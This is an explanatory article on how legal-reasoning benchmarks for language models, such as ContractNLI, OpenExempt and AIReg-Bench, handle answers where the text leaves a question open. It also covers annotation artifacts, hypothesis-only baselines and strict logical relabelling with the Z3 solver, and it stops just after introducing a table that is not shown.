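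The best system in the original paper was trained on the dataset and chose the right label 89.2% of the time. A system that ignored the contracts and gave each hypothesis its most common label would have scored 67.4%.

The newest scores come from models much weaker than the strongest of 2026. In March, *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) reported 77.5% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.6% for GPT-4o mini, averaged over five ways of prompting. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average of Vaddi's nine models from 57.0% to 65.5%. In September, *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reported between 70.5% and 72.9% for three sizes of the newer Qwen3.5, with reasoning switched off. The two studies sampled the contracts differently and used different prompts, so the lower figures don't show that the newer models read contracts less well.

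Kumaran and colleagues prompted the models to be conservative and not to infer unstated legal terms. But some inferences of this kind are correct under the official labels, as with the Representatives clause, so a model that followed the instruction strictly could lose marks. A score of 72% therefore doesn't show how many errors were over-inferences and how many came from the model being stricter than the annotators.

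### What LegalBench loses with two labels

*LegalBench* is a much larger collection that 40 contributors assembled from many sources. According to the breakdown in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in frontier models, 118 of LegalBench's 162 tasks concern interpreting legal language, and 14 of the 162 come from ContractNLI. Those 14 tasks replace the whole contract with a short excerpt, and the model must judge whether the excerpt supports a given assertion.

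The "supported" examples are the passages that the original annotators marked as evidence. The "unsupported" examples are either passages that contradict the assertion or random passages that the annotators had marked for a different assertion.

Merging "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one label, "unsupported", hides a difference that matters to clients. Suppose a company wants to show a file to an outside consultant. If the contract forbids this, the company has to negotiate a change. If the contract doesn't settle the matter, its lawyer can look to background law or ask the other side to clarify. A model that answers "unsupported" gets full marks in both cases, even if its advice to the company would have treated the contract's silence as a prohibition.

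Choosing passages at random also makes it easier to recognise when a passage doesn't address an assertion. A clause about reverse engineering obviously doesn't establish that the recipient may keep copies. Over-inference is more likely when a passage is on the right subject but doesn't establish the conclusion, and random selection will rarely produce such a passage. Using excerpts also removes the distant exceptions that the 2021 model failed to handle. A passage can support the assertion that the recipient may keep copies even though another clause in the same contract withdraws that permission.

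### Making the contracts harder

Kumaran and colleagues also tested what happens when ContractNLI items become harder but keep the same right answer. Their method, HARDEN, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite each contract in up to 44 ways over four rounds. Claude also checks that every version looks realistic and preserves the evidence for the original label. The tested model answers each version that passes ten times, and HARDEN keeps the versions with the lowest scores, except those the model never gets right.

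The table shows accuracy on the same 200 items before and after rewriting. For the middle column, Claude rewrote each contract only once, without seeing how the tested model performed.

| Model, reasoning off (September 2026) | Original | Rewritten once | After HARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 70.5% | 70.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 72.9% | 72.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 71.4% | 71.5% | 60.0% |

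One example involves an agreement between CombiChem and DuPont Pharmaceuticals. The hypothesis is that the recipient must return or destroy some of the information when the agreement ends, and the correct label is "not mentioned". Claude added an opening section of "whereas" clauses, a longer signature block and addresses for notices, none of which concern returning or destroying anything. The original operative clauses were unchanged. The largest Qwen model labelled the original correctly ten times out of ten, but the longer version only three times. Either wrong label would mean the model treated the contract as settling a question it leaves open.

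These results don't show how often ordinary boilerplate misleads a model, because HARDEN searches for the version that a particular model handles worst. The single rewrites, many of which also added boilerplate, hardly changed the scores. Some of the fall could also be luck, since the method favours versions that the model happened to answer badly in ten tries, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop from ten right answers to three.

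Some of the rewritten contracts may also no longer match their labels. In the study's main comparison with human judgment, people reviewed 40 rewritten items from its finance and medicine benchmarks. They accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 that Claude's check had rejected, so the comparison gives little evidence of how reliable the check is. Nobody made the same comparison for the contracts.

### Tests with a computed answer

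Other benchmarks avoid disputes over labels by using questions whose answers a program can calculate. SARA, a set of US tax problems from 2020, gives the model parts of the tax code and a short description of someone's affairs. The model has to decide whether a statement about that person follows from these, or work out the tax. SARA's creators encoded the statutes in Prolog, a logic programming language, and used the program to compute the official answers (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, *OpenExempt*, 2026). They had to write each case by hand, so there are only a few hundred.

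Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false. This works for a tax problem that states all the relevant facts, but it provides no way to label a statement as one that the law neither establishes nor rules out.

The statute task in COLIEE, an annual competition on legal text, also has only two answers. It uses yes/no questions from the Japanese bar exam, and the system has to decide whether the relevant articles of the Civil Code entail a statement or its negation. Examiners write such questions to have a definite answer, so a candidate who replied that the Code doesn't settle the matter would be wrong.

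OpenExempt is a more recent and much larger test of the same kind, with 9,765 problems in US bankruptcy law. People who file for bankruptcy can use exemptions to protect some of their property from creditors, such as up to $4,450 of a car's value. Each problem gives the model the statutes and a description of the debtor. The model may have to work out which state's law applies, which exemptions cover each item, or how to divide the exemptions so that creditors get as little as possible. Legal experts encoded the statutes and classified more than 500 possible assets, and a program computes the answers from this information.

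Servantez and colleagues removed the parts of the law that could cause disagreement. They left out exemptions that depend on whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and they deleted references to outside statutes or copied in the relevant text. Their published example also states assumptions that a lawyer might otherwise make silently, namely that a married couple owns everything jointly and that all items are for personal use, unless the facts state otherwise. Because these assumptions are written into the question, the model doesn't have to notice that the answer depends on them.

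The January 2026 study tested 13 models, the newest released in 2025. It measured performance by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. On the hardest task, finding the best overall use of the exemptions, GPT-5 scored 0.933 on basic cases and 0.404 on advanced ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.938 and 0.518. No model scored above 0.63 on any task in the advanced set.

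Much of the difficulty is keeping track of many steps. To decide which state's law applies, the model has to trace where the debtor lived before filing. The reasoning models were perfect or nearly perfect when the debtor had lived in one place, but all of their scores had dropped sharply by the fourth residence. Irrelevant facts, such as the debtor's name being on a savings account that really belongs to a nephew, also lowered scores more in longer problems. The strongest models coped with these distractions in the simpler tasks but scored lower because of them on the hardest one. OpenExempt is therefore good evidence of how well models apply clear rules to complicated facts, but it provides almost no evidence about what they do when the rule is unclear.

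### Judging compliance with the EU AI Act

Regulations often use standards that no program can apply, such as a requirement for appropriate human oversight. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act as legal experts do. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts from the technical documents of fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applicants. The model being tested receives an excerpt and one article of the Act, rates the probability that the system complies from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and explains its rating.

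Three people with legal training rated each excerpt on the same scale, and the official answer is the middle of their three ratings. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the official answers was 0.863 and GPT-5's was 0.849, by a similar measure. Gemini was within one point of the official answer on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and stricter on 1.7%.

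A rating from 1 to 5 can express doubt, unlike a yes or no, but not the reason for it. A 3 might mean that the excerpt omits an important fact, that the article is vague or that the system complies only in part. An omitted fact requires more documents, whereas a vague article requires legal advice.

Using the middle rating as the official answer also hides disagreement among the experts. The three experts rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5, so the official answer was 5, meaning that compliance was very likely. A model that chose 3 because experts could reasonably differ would be two points off.

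### The same insurance question in nine formats

Some US judges have begun to ask language models what legal words mean. In an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He argued that models can help predict how people use words because they have trained on so much everyday writing. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea, and the same group's *Prompting from the bench* (2026) gives a longer account.

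The researchers used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. Each contains the policy's definition of a type of cover, a description of a loss and a question about whether the policy covers it. The researchers gave 15 models every scenario in nine formats. Some formats reversed the order of "yes" and "no" or listed the options as A and B. In others, the question was whether the model agreed (or disagreed) that the policyholder was covered (or not covered). The content of the question stayed the same, so a consistent model would give the same judgment about coverage all nine times.

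That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three small models gave the same answer to every scenario in the plain yes/no format. The version of Llama 70B not trained to follow instructions judged 67% of the losses to be covered when asked whether it agreed that "John is covered by the insurance", but 23% when asked whether it agreed that he was not covered. A party to a lawsuit could exploit this by rewording the question until the model gave a favorable answer.

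GPT-4 was more consistent than the headline figure suggests. It gave the same judgment in all nine formats on only 5 scenarios, but in at least seven of the nine on 125. Some formats, such as "do you disagree" followed by a statement containing "not", are confusing for people too, so the results partly measure how well models handle negation. But even without the four most disruptive formats, the models' judgments were unanimous in only a third of cases.

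The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 ordinary Americans who had judged the same scenarios. GPT-4 did best when asked in the plain yes/no format. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each loss was covered (R² = 0.60). With the most favourable cut-off for converting those probabilities to yes/no answers, it matched the majority of people on 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

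In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The question in the prompt was how people would understand "internal source", which a bathtub arguably is, so its answer may not have accounted for the more obvious problem that paint isn't water.

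Purushothama and colleagues report that Martínez found GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from decided US cases. Martínez concluded that, under controlled conditions, models track what ordinary people think at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

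These findings only partly hold for newer models. The 2025 and 2026 papers didn't test reasoning models, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that its results may understate what models can do. In a follow-up, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers across question formats, but those answers still didn't match human judgments well. *Speaking of Language*, an April 2026 overview, similarly reports that the strongest commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but can still give an implausible answer when they must choose between yes and no.

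People in the survey could answer "covered", "not covered" or "can't decide", but the models weren't given the "can't decide" option. The comparison used only the share of people who answered "covered", so it treated "can't decide" the same as "not covered". If half the people thought a policy covered the loss and the other half couldn't decide, the result would look the same as an even split between "covered" and "not covered".

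### Two kinds of right answer

When asked whether the supplier may keep a consenting customer's records for 18 months, a model has to apply the supplier's two-year rule and answer yes. When asked whether the customer can withdraw her consent, it has to recognise that the rule leaves this open. A model could answer every question of the first kind correctly and still invent an answer to every question of the second kind.

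| Test | Possible answers | Source of the official answers | Can "the text leaves it open" be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Entailed, contradicted, not mentioned | One researcher, with two crowdworkers | Yes |
| ContractNLI tasks in LegalBench | Supported, unsupported | ContractNLI's evidence passages | No, silence counts as "unsupported" |
| SARA | Whether a statement follows, or an amount of tax | A program | No |
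| COLIEE statute task | The statement or its negation | Bar examiners | No |
| OpenExempt | States, exemptions and dollar amounts | A program using experts' encodings | No |
| AIReg-Bench | A rating from 1 to 5 | The middle of three experts' ratings | Only as a middling rating |
| Insurance scenarios | Covered, not covered | A survey of ordinary people | No, though people could choose "can't decide" |

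Tests without the third answer are useful. A firm that wants software to calculate exemptions should prefer a model that does well on OpenExempt. But a high score on it is no reason to trust the model's summary of a lease. In a two-answer test, a model never loses marks for choosing an answer too readily, because one of the two is always right.

ContractNLI penalises over-inference, but its overall accuracy figure combines this error with others. The share of "not mentioned" items that a model labels "entailed" would be a more useful measure of over-inference. Even this would mix easy items, where the contract has nothing on the subject, with harder ones, where a nearby clause hints at the answer.

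A further problem is that a model can score well without seeing the text of the hypotheses, because they are fixed. Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol and retrained their larger BERT model. The model could still learn which contract wording usually went with which label for each symbol, and its accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%.

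## Can a model score well without using the text?

Koreeda and Manning's BERT model lost little accuracy without the hypotheses. Researchers more often run the reverse test, in which they hide the premise (the statute or contract, in a legal benchmark) and train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a contract entails a statement without reading the contract, so this "hypothesis-only" classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label. But on several well-known datasets it does much better.

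### Clues in hypotheses written to order

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. To create them, crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence about it that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the true sentence was that at least three people were on the dock. The possible one was that she sold the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she was not taking money for any of the sticks.

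*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports the same habits throughout the corpus. To write a true sentence quickly, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "at least". To write a possibly true sentence, they added a plausible detail, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". To write a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photograph were asleep. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample answers for a caption about two dogs in a field mentioned "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets "sitting on a couch".

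Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact, because it comes from how people made the dataset and reveals the label without any inference. Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect with fastText, a simple program that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items from the hypotheses alone, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

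They then divided the SNLI test items into those fastText got right and those it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, read both sentences and scored 86.5% overall, but its accuracy was 93.4% on the items fastText got right and only 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the harder group probably contains more mislabelled and ambiguous items. But a model that relied only on the premise and its relation to the hypothesis would be unlikely to do so much better where the wording gave the answer away.

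Other collections had the same problem. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI (69.0% accuracy) and MultiNLI (about 55%), the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the task. Among the SNLI hypotheses they counted, all 52 that contained the word "Nobody" were contradictions.

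One of their results had a different explanation. A dataset about the roles people and things play in events includes questions such as whether somebody in a sentence was sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result of 80.6% from models that used both sentences. It could predict that "experts" were sentient and that "the campaign" was not. Poliak and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of the world, not strictly to a fault in the data. That distinction hardly matters to someone checking a contract, because a model that has learned what contracts usually provide can also answer without using the one it was given.

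### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of crowdworkers to write test items. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the same instructions SNLI's crowdworkers had received. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each writer's sentences: Naive Bayes, which uses only the words a sentence contains, and the more capable BERT.

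| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

The models' hypotheses revealed the correct label more often than the crowdworkers' did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, in a training set of about 134,000 pairs. Its hypotheses also shared patterns with the crowdworkers'. BERT, trained only on the crowdworkers' hypotheses, scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the crowdworkers' own. GPT-4 had not simply copied SNLI, since its sentences shared few words with the originals. But many of the words that revealed the label, for all three models, appeared in the instructions, so the models may have been imitating the examples there.

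Those models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter what the models wrote. A newer model with better instructions might vary its sentences more. But the check is easy to run, and it applies to legal benchmarks too. For example, GPT-4.1 mini wrote all 120 excerpts in AIReg-Bench, and the equivalent test would be to have a model rate each excerpt without seeing the article of the AI Act.

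### The usual answer in a set of contracts

ContractNLI avoids clues of this kind because nobody wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. But it uses the same 17 hypotheses for every contract, so a model can take a different shortcut and learn the usual answer to each hypothesis.

Suppose a test set contains 100 supply contracts and pairs each with the same three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Entailed | Not mentioned | Contradicted |
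|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier may keep some customer records | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| The supplier must delete the records when the contract ends | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The customer can withdraw her agreement | 25 | 70 | 5 |

Always answering "entailed" gets 165 of the 300 items right, or 55%. Giving the usual answer to each hypothesis gets 90 + 50 + 70 = 210 right, or 70%, without reading any contracts. A model that scores 80%, or 240 items, could be right on all 210 items where the usual answer is correct but on only 30 of the other 90, which are the main reason to read the contracts.

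The shortcut also leads to over-inference. The contracts are silent on 118 of the 300 items, but for 48 of these (the 8 and the 40) the usual answer is "entailed", so a model using the shortcut will report a permission or duty that the contract doesn't contain.

Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, ran this kind of test on the real ContractNLI. Their lookup table gave an answer for each hypothesis without using any contract text. They tested it on the same 2,091 items as several language models.

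| System (October 2026) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common label | 46.3% |
| Lookup table, no contract | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on ContractNLI's labels | 89.6% |

These figures make some published scores look less impressive. Kumaran and colleagues described the Qwen models' 70.5% to 72.9% on ContractNLI as far above chance, which is 33% with three labels. But those scores are only 5 to 7 points above the lookup table. (Their sample had 200 items, on which the lookup table might score somewhat differently.)

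The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.2 used the shortcut. The lookup table depends on the usual answers in this dataset, whereas the researchers didn't train GPT-5.2 on ContractNLI. GPT-5.2 may have learned what non-disclosure agreements usually contain, which would help it get some answers right without using the text. Its original training data may also have included ContractNLI, which has been public since 2021. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities from careful reading.

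The untrained Qwen3.5-9B correctly labelled 533 of the 903 items that the contracts did not mention. At most 25 of its other 370 answers were unreadable, so it must have wrongly reported an entailment or a contradiction for at least 345 of the 903 items, or 38%.

Training on the labels raised the number of correct "not mentioned" answers from 533 to 808. A model could make some of this gain by learning the usual answer to each hypothesis. To find out how much, Nayakanti and colleagues took the untrained model's answers and adjusted them, hypothesis by hypothesis, to correct the mistakes it typically made on the training data. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while training raised it by 14.9. The usual answers therefore probably explain a small part of the gain, although the researchers can't rule out that the model had already seen the dataset.

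Results from a 2021 BERT model show more clearly what reliance on usual answers would look like. Koreeda and Manning examined contracts in which a rule and its exception appeared in the same sentence or list item. The model was right 92% of the time when the correct label was the more common of "entailed" and "contradicted" for that hypothesis, and 40% of the time when it was the rarer one.

### Taking the rule away

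In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the rule they are given when they judge compliance. Their prompts contained a rule, a description of what somebody had done and the question of whether it complied with the rule. They took up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas, including the GDPR, US health privacy law and the policies of online platforms.

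They then kept the description the same and either deleted the rule, swapped it for a rule from another area, or negated it by turning "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the three kinds of edit.

| Model | Flip rate | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.094 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
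| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.089 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.081 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.070 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.013 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

If the verdicts before and after a change had been unrelated, about half would have flipped. Llama Guard is a safety filter built around 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and the researchers had to put the legal rule where those categories normally go. It answered "compliant" almost every time, so its low flip rate is weak evidence of how it handles rules.

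The other four models were almost as accurate without the rule, and two were slightly more accurate. The models may be ignoring rules, or most of the cases may be easy, which would be less of a concern. Without seeing the text of a privacy law, a model can still answer that a hospital shouldn't post its patients' records online, and it may have learned the law in training.

Sadhu and colleagues tested the milder explanation by looking at the cases a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each of the four general-purpose models had between 94 and 187 such cases, out of nearly 4,000. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts on these cases, compared with 8% to 12% on the full set. So these models do respond to a rule when they can't answer correctly without it.

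This control is helpful but weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers chose cases in which deleting the rule had already changed the verdict. Swapping the rule also removes the original, so a second change is not surprising. Only Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdicts clearly more often than its overall mix of answers would predict (78% against a predicted 67%).

When the researchers negated the rule, only 6% to 14% of the general-purpose models' verdicts changed, and easy cases can't fully explain this either. If a rule states that a firm "must not" encrypt its customers' data, a firm that encrypts the data has broken it, even if every real privacy law requires the opposite. The models probably answered according to what such rules normally require. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it included only the first 300 characters of each rule, and some of the altered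 words may have come later.

All five are open models from 2024, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of December 2026. The rates also vary with the material. On 387 ContractNLI items, Llama 3.3 70B had a flip rate of 0.318 and an accuracy of 78.6%. In that test, the researchers treated the hypothesis as the rule and changed it but not the contract, so the result doesn't show whether the model read the contract.

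In another test, the prompt included the whole rule and told the model to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse on the cases the change was meant to help.

Naming the right authority is also not good evidence that a model used it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required seven open models to name the treaty article, precedent or obligation behind each verdict. The models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of answers, often by repeating it from the question. When the researchers asked about an unrelated obligation in the same contract, the verdict changed in 43% to 50% of cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts were surely correct, since one contract can contain both obligations, but the obligation a model named did not show which verdicts were correct.

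### Filtering and reweighting the training data

The most direct remedy is to delete the training items whose wording reveals the label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched SNLI for short word patterns that usually went with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mentioned "video games" were contradictions. They removed items with strong patterns and retrained several models. They then tested the models on "easy" items, where the patterns pointed to the right label, and "hard" items, where they pointed to a wrong one.

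With one setting, the filter kept 43.8% of the training data. A model called InferSent, trained on that data, scored 61.5% on hard items and 86.4% on easy ones. When trained on a random sample of the same size, it scored 56.0% and 96.9%. Filtering cut the gap between easy and hard items from 41 points to 25, but about two-thirds of that change came from worse results on easy items. Overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. A stricter filter kept 4% of the data and cut the gap to under 9 points, but overall accuracy dropped to 66.9%.

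Gururangan and colleagues had also foreseen that if a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction, because the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses. Deletion may also remove examples from which a model could learn something true, such as that every dog is an animal.

Reweighting keeps all the items but changes how much each one counts in training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each item the weight

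w = 1 / P(y | h)

where P(y | h) is the probability of the correct label y given only the hypothesis h. Suppose that, judging by its wording, "Nobody is outside" has a 95% chance of being a contradiction and a 4% chance of being entailed. An item where it is a contradiction gets a weight of about 1.05, and one where it is entailed gets a weight of 25. The rare items then balance the common ones, and the wording no longer predicts the label. In practice, a small error in a probability near zero changes the weight enormously, so the researchers added a smoothing term that limits the largest weights.

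After reweighting with moderate smoothing, a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI did little better than guessing. The full model, DIIN, improved from 73.8% to 75.4% on hard items but fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on easy ones. On two datasets built differently, where the old clues should help less, its accuracy rose by only about half a point. Reweighting therefore removed the shortcut but did little to improve the model's use of the text.

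A recent variant lost less accuracy, but its benefit is hard to judge. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gave less weight to items on which a hypothesis-only model was confident. A small model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. But even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so it is unclear how much the small model relied on the hypothesis alone to begin with.

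These methods were designed for clues in the wording of hypotheses. They would not work as simply on a set of contracts with fixed hypotheses, because deleting every item with the usual answer would teach a model to expect unusual answers.

### Changing the text to test the model

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and design a test that a model can't pass by using a shortcut. Such a test can use minimal pairs, in which two items are almost identical but a small change to the text changes the correct label. One example uses the supplier's rule and the statement "Without written agreement, a supplier may not keep the records." The correct label is "neutral" when the rule permits keeping records "if the customer agrees in writing", and "entailed" when the rule has "only if" instead.

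If two test items differ only in the rule and have different correct answers, a model that ignores the rule gives the same answer to both. It can get half the individual items right but never a whole pair, so it scores zero when a pair counts only if both answers are right. Researchers have built strict pairs of this kind from ContractNLI. Writing good pairs takes skill, because the writer has to be sure that each change to the rule alters the label, and a careless writer can introduce new artifacts.

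A premise-deletion test takes less work. The tester removes the contract and asks the same questions. If a model still reports that the customer can withdraw her agreement, the answer did not come from the contract. On a dataset, a hypothesis-only classifier measures how much of the benchmark someone could solve without the text. The test can also be run on a finished model by deleting the text from its prompt, which measures what that model does without it. GPT-5.4, for example, accepted 96% of "not all" statements with no passage to read.

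### Why silence is the hardest answer to check

A single clause can show that a contract entails something, but a reader has to check every clause to show that the contract doesn't mention it. The contracts in ContractNLI average about 78 sentences and list items. Guessing therefore saves a model the most work when the contract doesn't mention something, and knowledge of similar contracts makes the guess easy. If nearly all supply contracts let customers withdraw their consent, a model that relies on this pattern will wrongly report that right in the contracts that omit it.

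Training on crowdsourced data can also teach a model the wrong idea of "neutral". SNLI's workers usually wrote neutral sentences by adding colourful details, and Liu and colleagues found that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "tall human" were neutral. A model can learn from this that neutral statements contain extra adjectives and purposes. But "The customer can withdraw the agreement" is short and plain, like many of SNLI's entailed sentences, and nothing in its wording shows that the contract does not address withdrawal.

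The usual checks are also weakest for "not mentioned" answers. A model can quote a passage to support an entailment, but it has no passage to quote for "not mentioned". Deleting the contract doesn't help much either, because "not mentioned" then becomes the right answer to every question. If a model gives that answer both with and without the contract, we can't tell whether it read the contract carefully or guessed.

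Adding text is a better test. A tester could take a contract that doesn't cover withdrawal and insert "The customer may withdraw her agreement by written notice." The answer should change from "not mentioned" to "entailed", and a model that was only guessing will probably miss the change. The tester could then replace that sentence with "The customer may change her contact address by written notice." This has much of the same wording but doesn't cover withdrawal, so the answer should go back to "not mentioned".

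## What happens when models are held to strict logical entailment?

Inserting a clause shows whether a model's answer depends on the contract, but someone still has to decide which answer is correct. ContractNLI's official labels don't follow strict entailment. For example, the Representatives clause is labelled as entailing that employees may see confidential information, although this conclusion needs an unstated premise. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabels part of the dataset so that contract text P entails a statement H only if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, then tests five models against the new labels.

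### Relabelling the contracts

Under the new definitions, a clause is "neutral" toward a hypothesis if it is about something else, or if it addresses the subject but the hypothesis follows only with an extra premise. In one contract, the recipient may use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The researchers marked this neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose, which the parties could have settled by email, for example.

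| Original label | New label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

The paper says the researchers relabelled 400 items, but its totals for the new labels (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral) add up to 500. The 109 changes are therefore either 27% or 22% of the items, depending on which number is correct.

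Strictness may not explain all of these changes. The published examples use a single clause as the premise, and the paper leaves reasoning across a whole contract to future work. The annotators also had to mark an item neutral if it depended on a missing definition. In some of the 71 cases, the rest of the contract might have supplied the premise the clause lacked.

The researchers then wrote minimal pairs for some of the items that had become neutral. They kept the clause and changed the hypothesis just enough for the clause to entail or contradict it, which brought the dataset to 610 items. The other items repeat ContractNLI's 17 hypotheses, so a model trained on the new dataset could learn that an unfamiliar hypothesis is never neutral. Pairs that change the contract instead are a better check of whether a model reads it.

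### From a clause to a solver

Some of the tests used Z3, an open-source SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether any possible situation makes a set of formulas true. Z3 can't process English, so the language model first has to translate the text. The model picks out the clauses that are relevant to the hypothesis and chooses one name for expressions with the same meaning, so that "share" and "disclose" don't become unrelated symbols. It then writes the clauses and the hypothesis in first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some things and how they are related. Finally, it turns the formulas into code that Z3 can run.

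The supplier's rule shows how this works. Let Agreed(c) mean that customer c has agreed in writing, and MayKeep(c, m) that the supplier may keep her records for m months. The rule becomes:

For every c and m: if Agreed(c) and m ≤ 24, then MayKeep(c, m).

To test the one-year statement, the software gives Z3 this formula and the statement's negation, which says that some customer has agreed but the supplier may not keep her records for 12 months. Since 12 is less than 24, the rule requires MayKeep(c, 12) for that customer, so no situation satisfies both formulas. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", which means the statement is entailed.

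The denial of the ban on keeping records without agreement is that the supplier may keep the records of some customer who has not agreed. Z3 finds a situation in which both this denial and the rule are true, because the rule covers only customers who have agreed. The rule and the ban can also both be true, so the ban is neutral.

Suppose the model translates "if" as "if and only if", or adds an axiom (a formula that the solver takes as given) that suppliers need agreement to keep records. Z3 will then correctly find that the formulas entail the ban, but it guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the translation. The prompt in this study made such additions more likely because it instructed the model to write out assumptions from the legal context of contracts as formulas. The new labels were designed to exclude those assumptions.

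### How the models scored

Each model classified the items in four ways. With the "guidelines" prompt, it received the annotators' instructions and answered directly. With the "structured" prompt, it also answered directly, but received the instructions for the formal method. In the third method, it wrote the formulas and then gave the verdict itself, although the prompt asked for the solver's result. In the fourth, Z3 ran the model's code.

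| Accuracy on the new labels | Guidelines | Structured | Model's verdict on formulas | Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%, according to the paper. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026.

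Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. That is true of the third method for Claude, Qwen and Llama, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the guidelines alone. The structured prompt made all five models worse.

The next table shows how often each model marked a neutral item as entailed, which is the error closest to over-inference.

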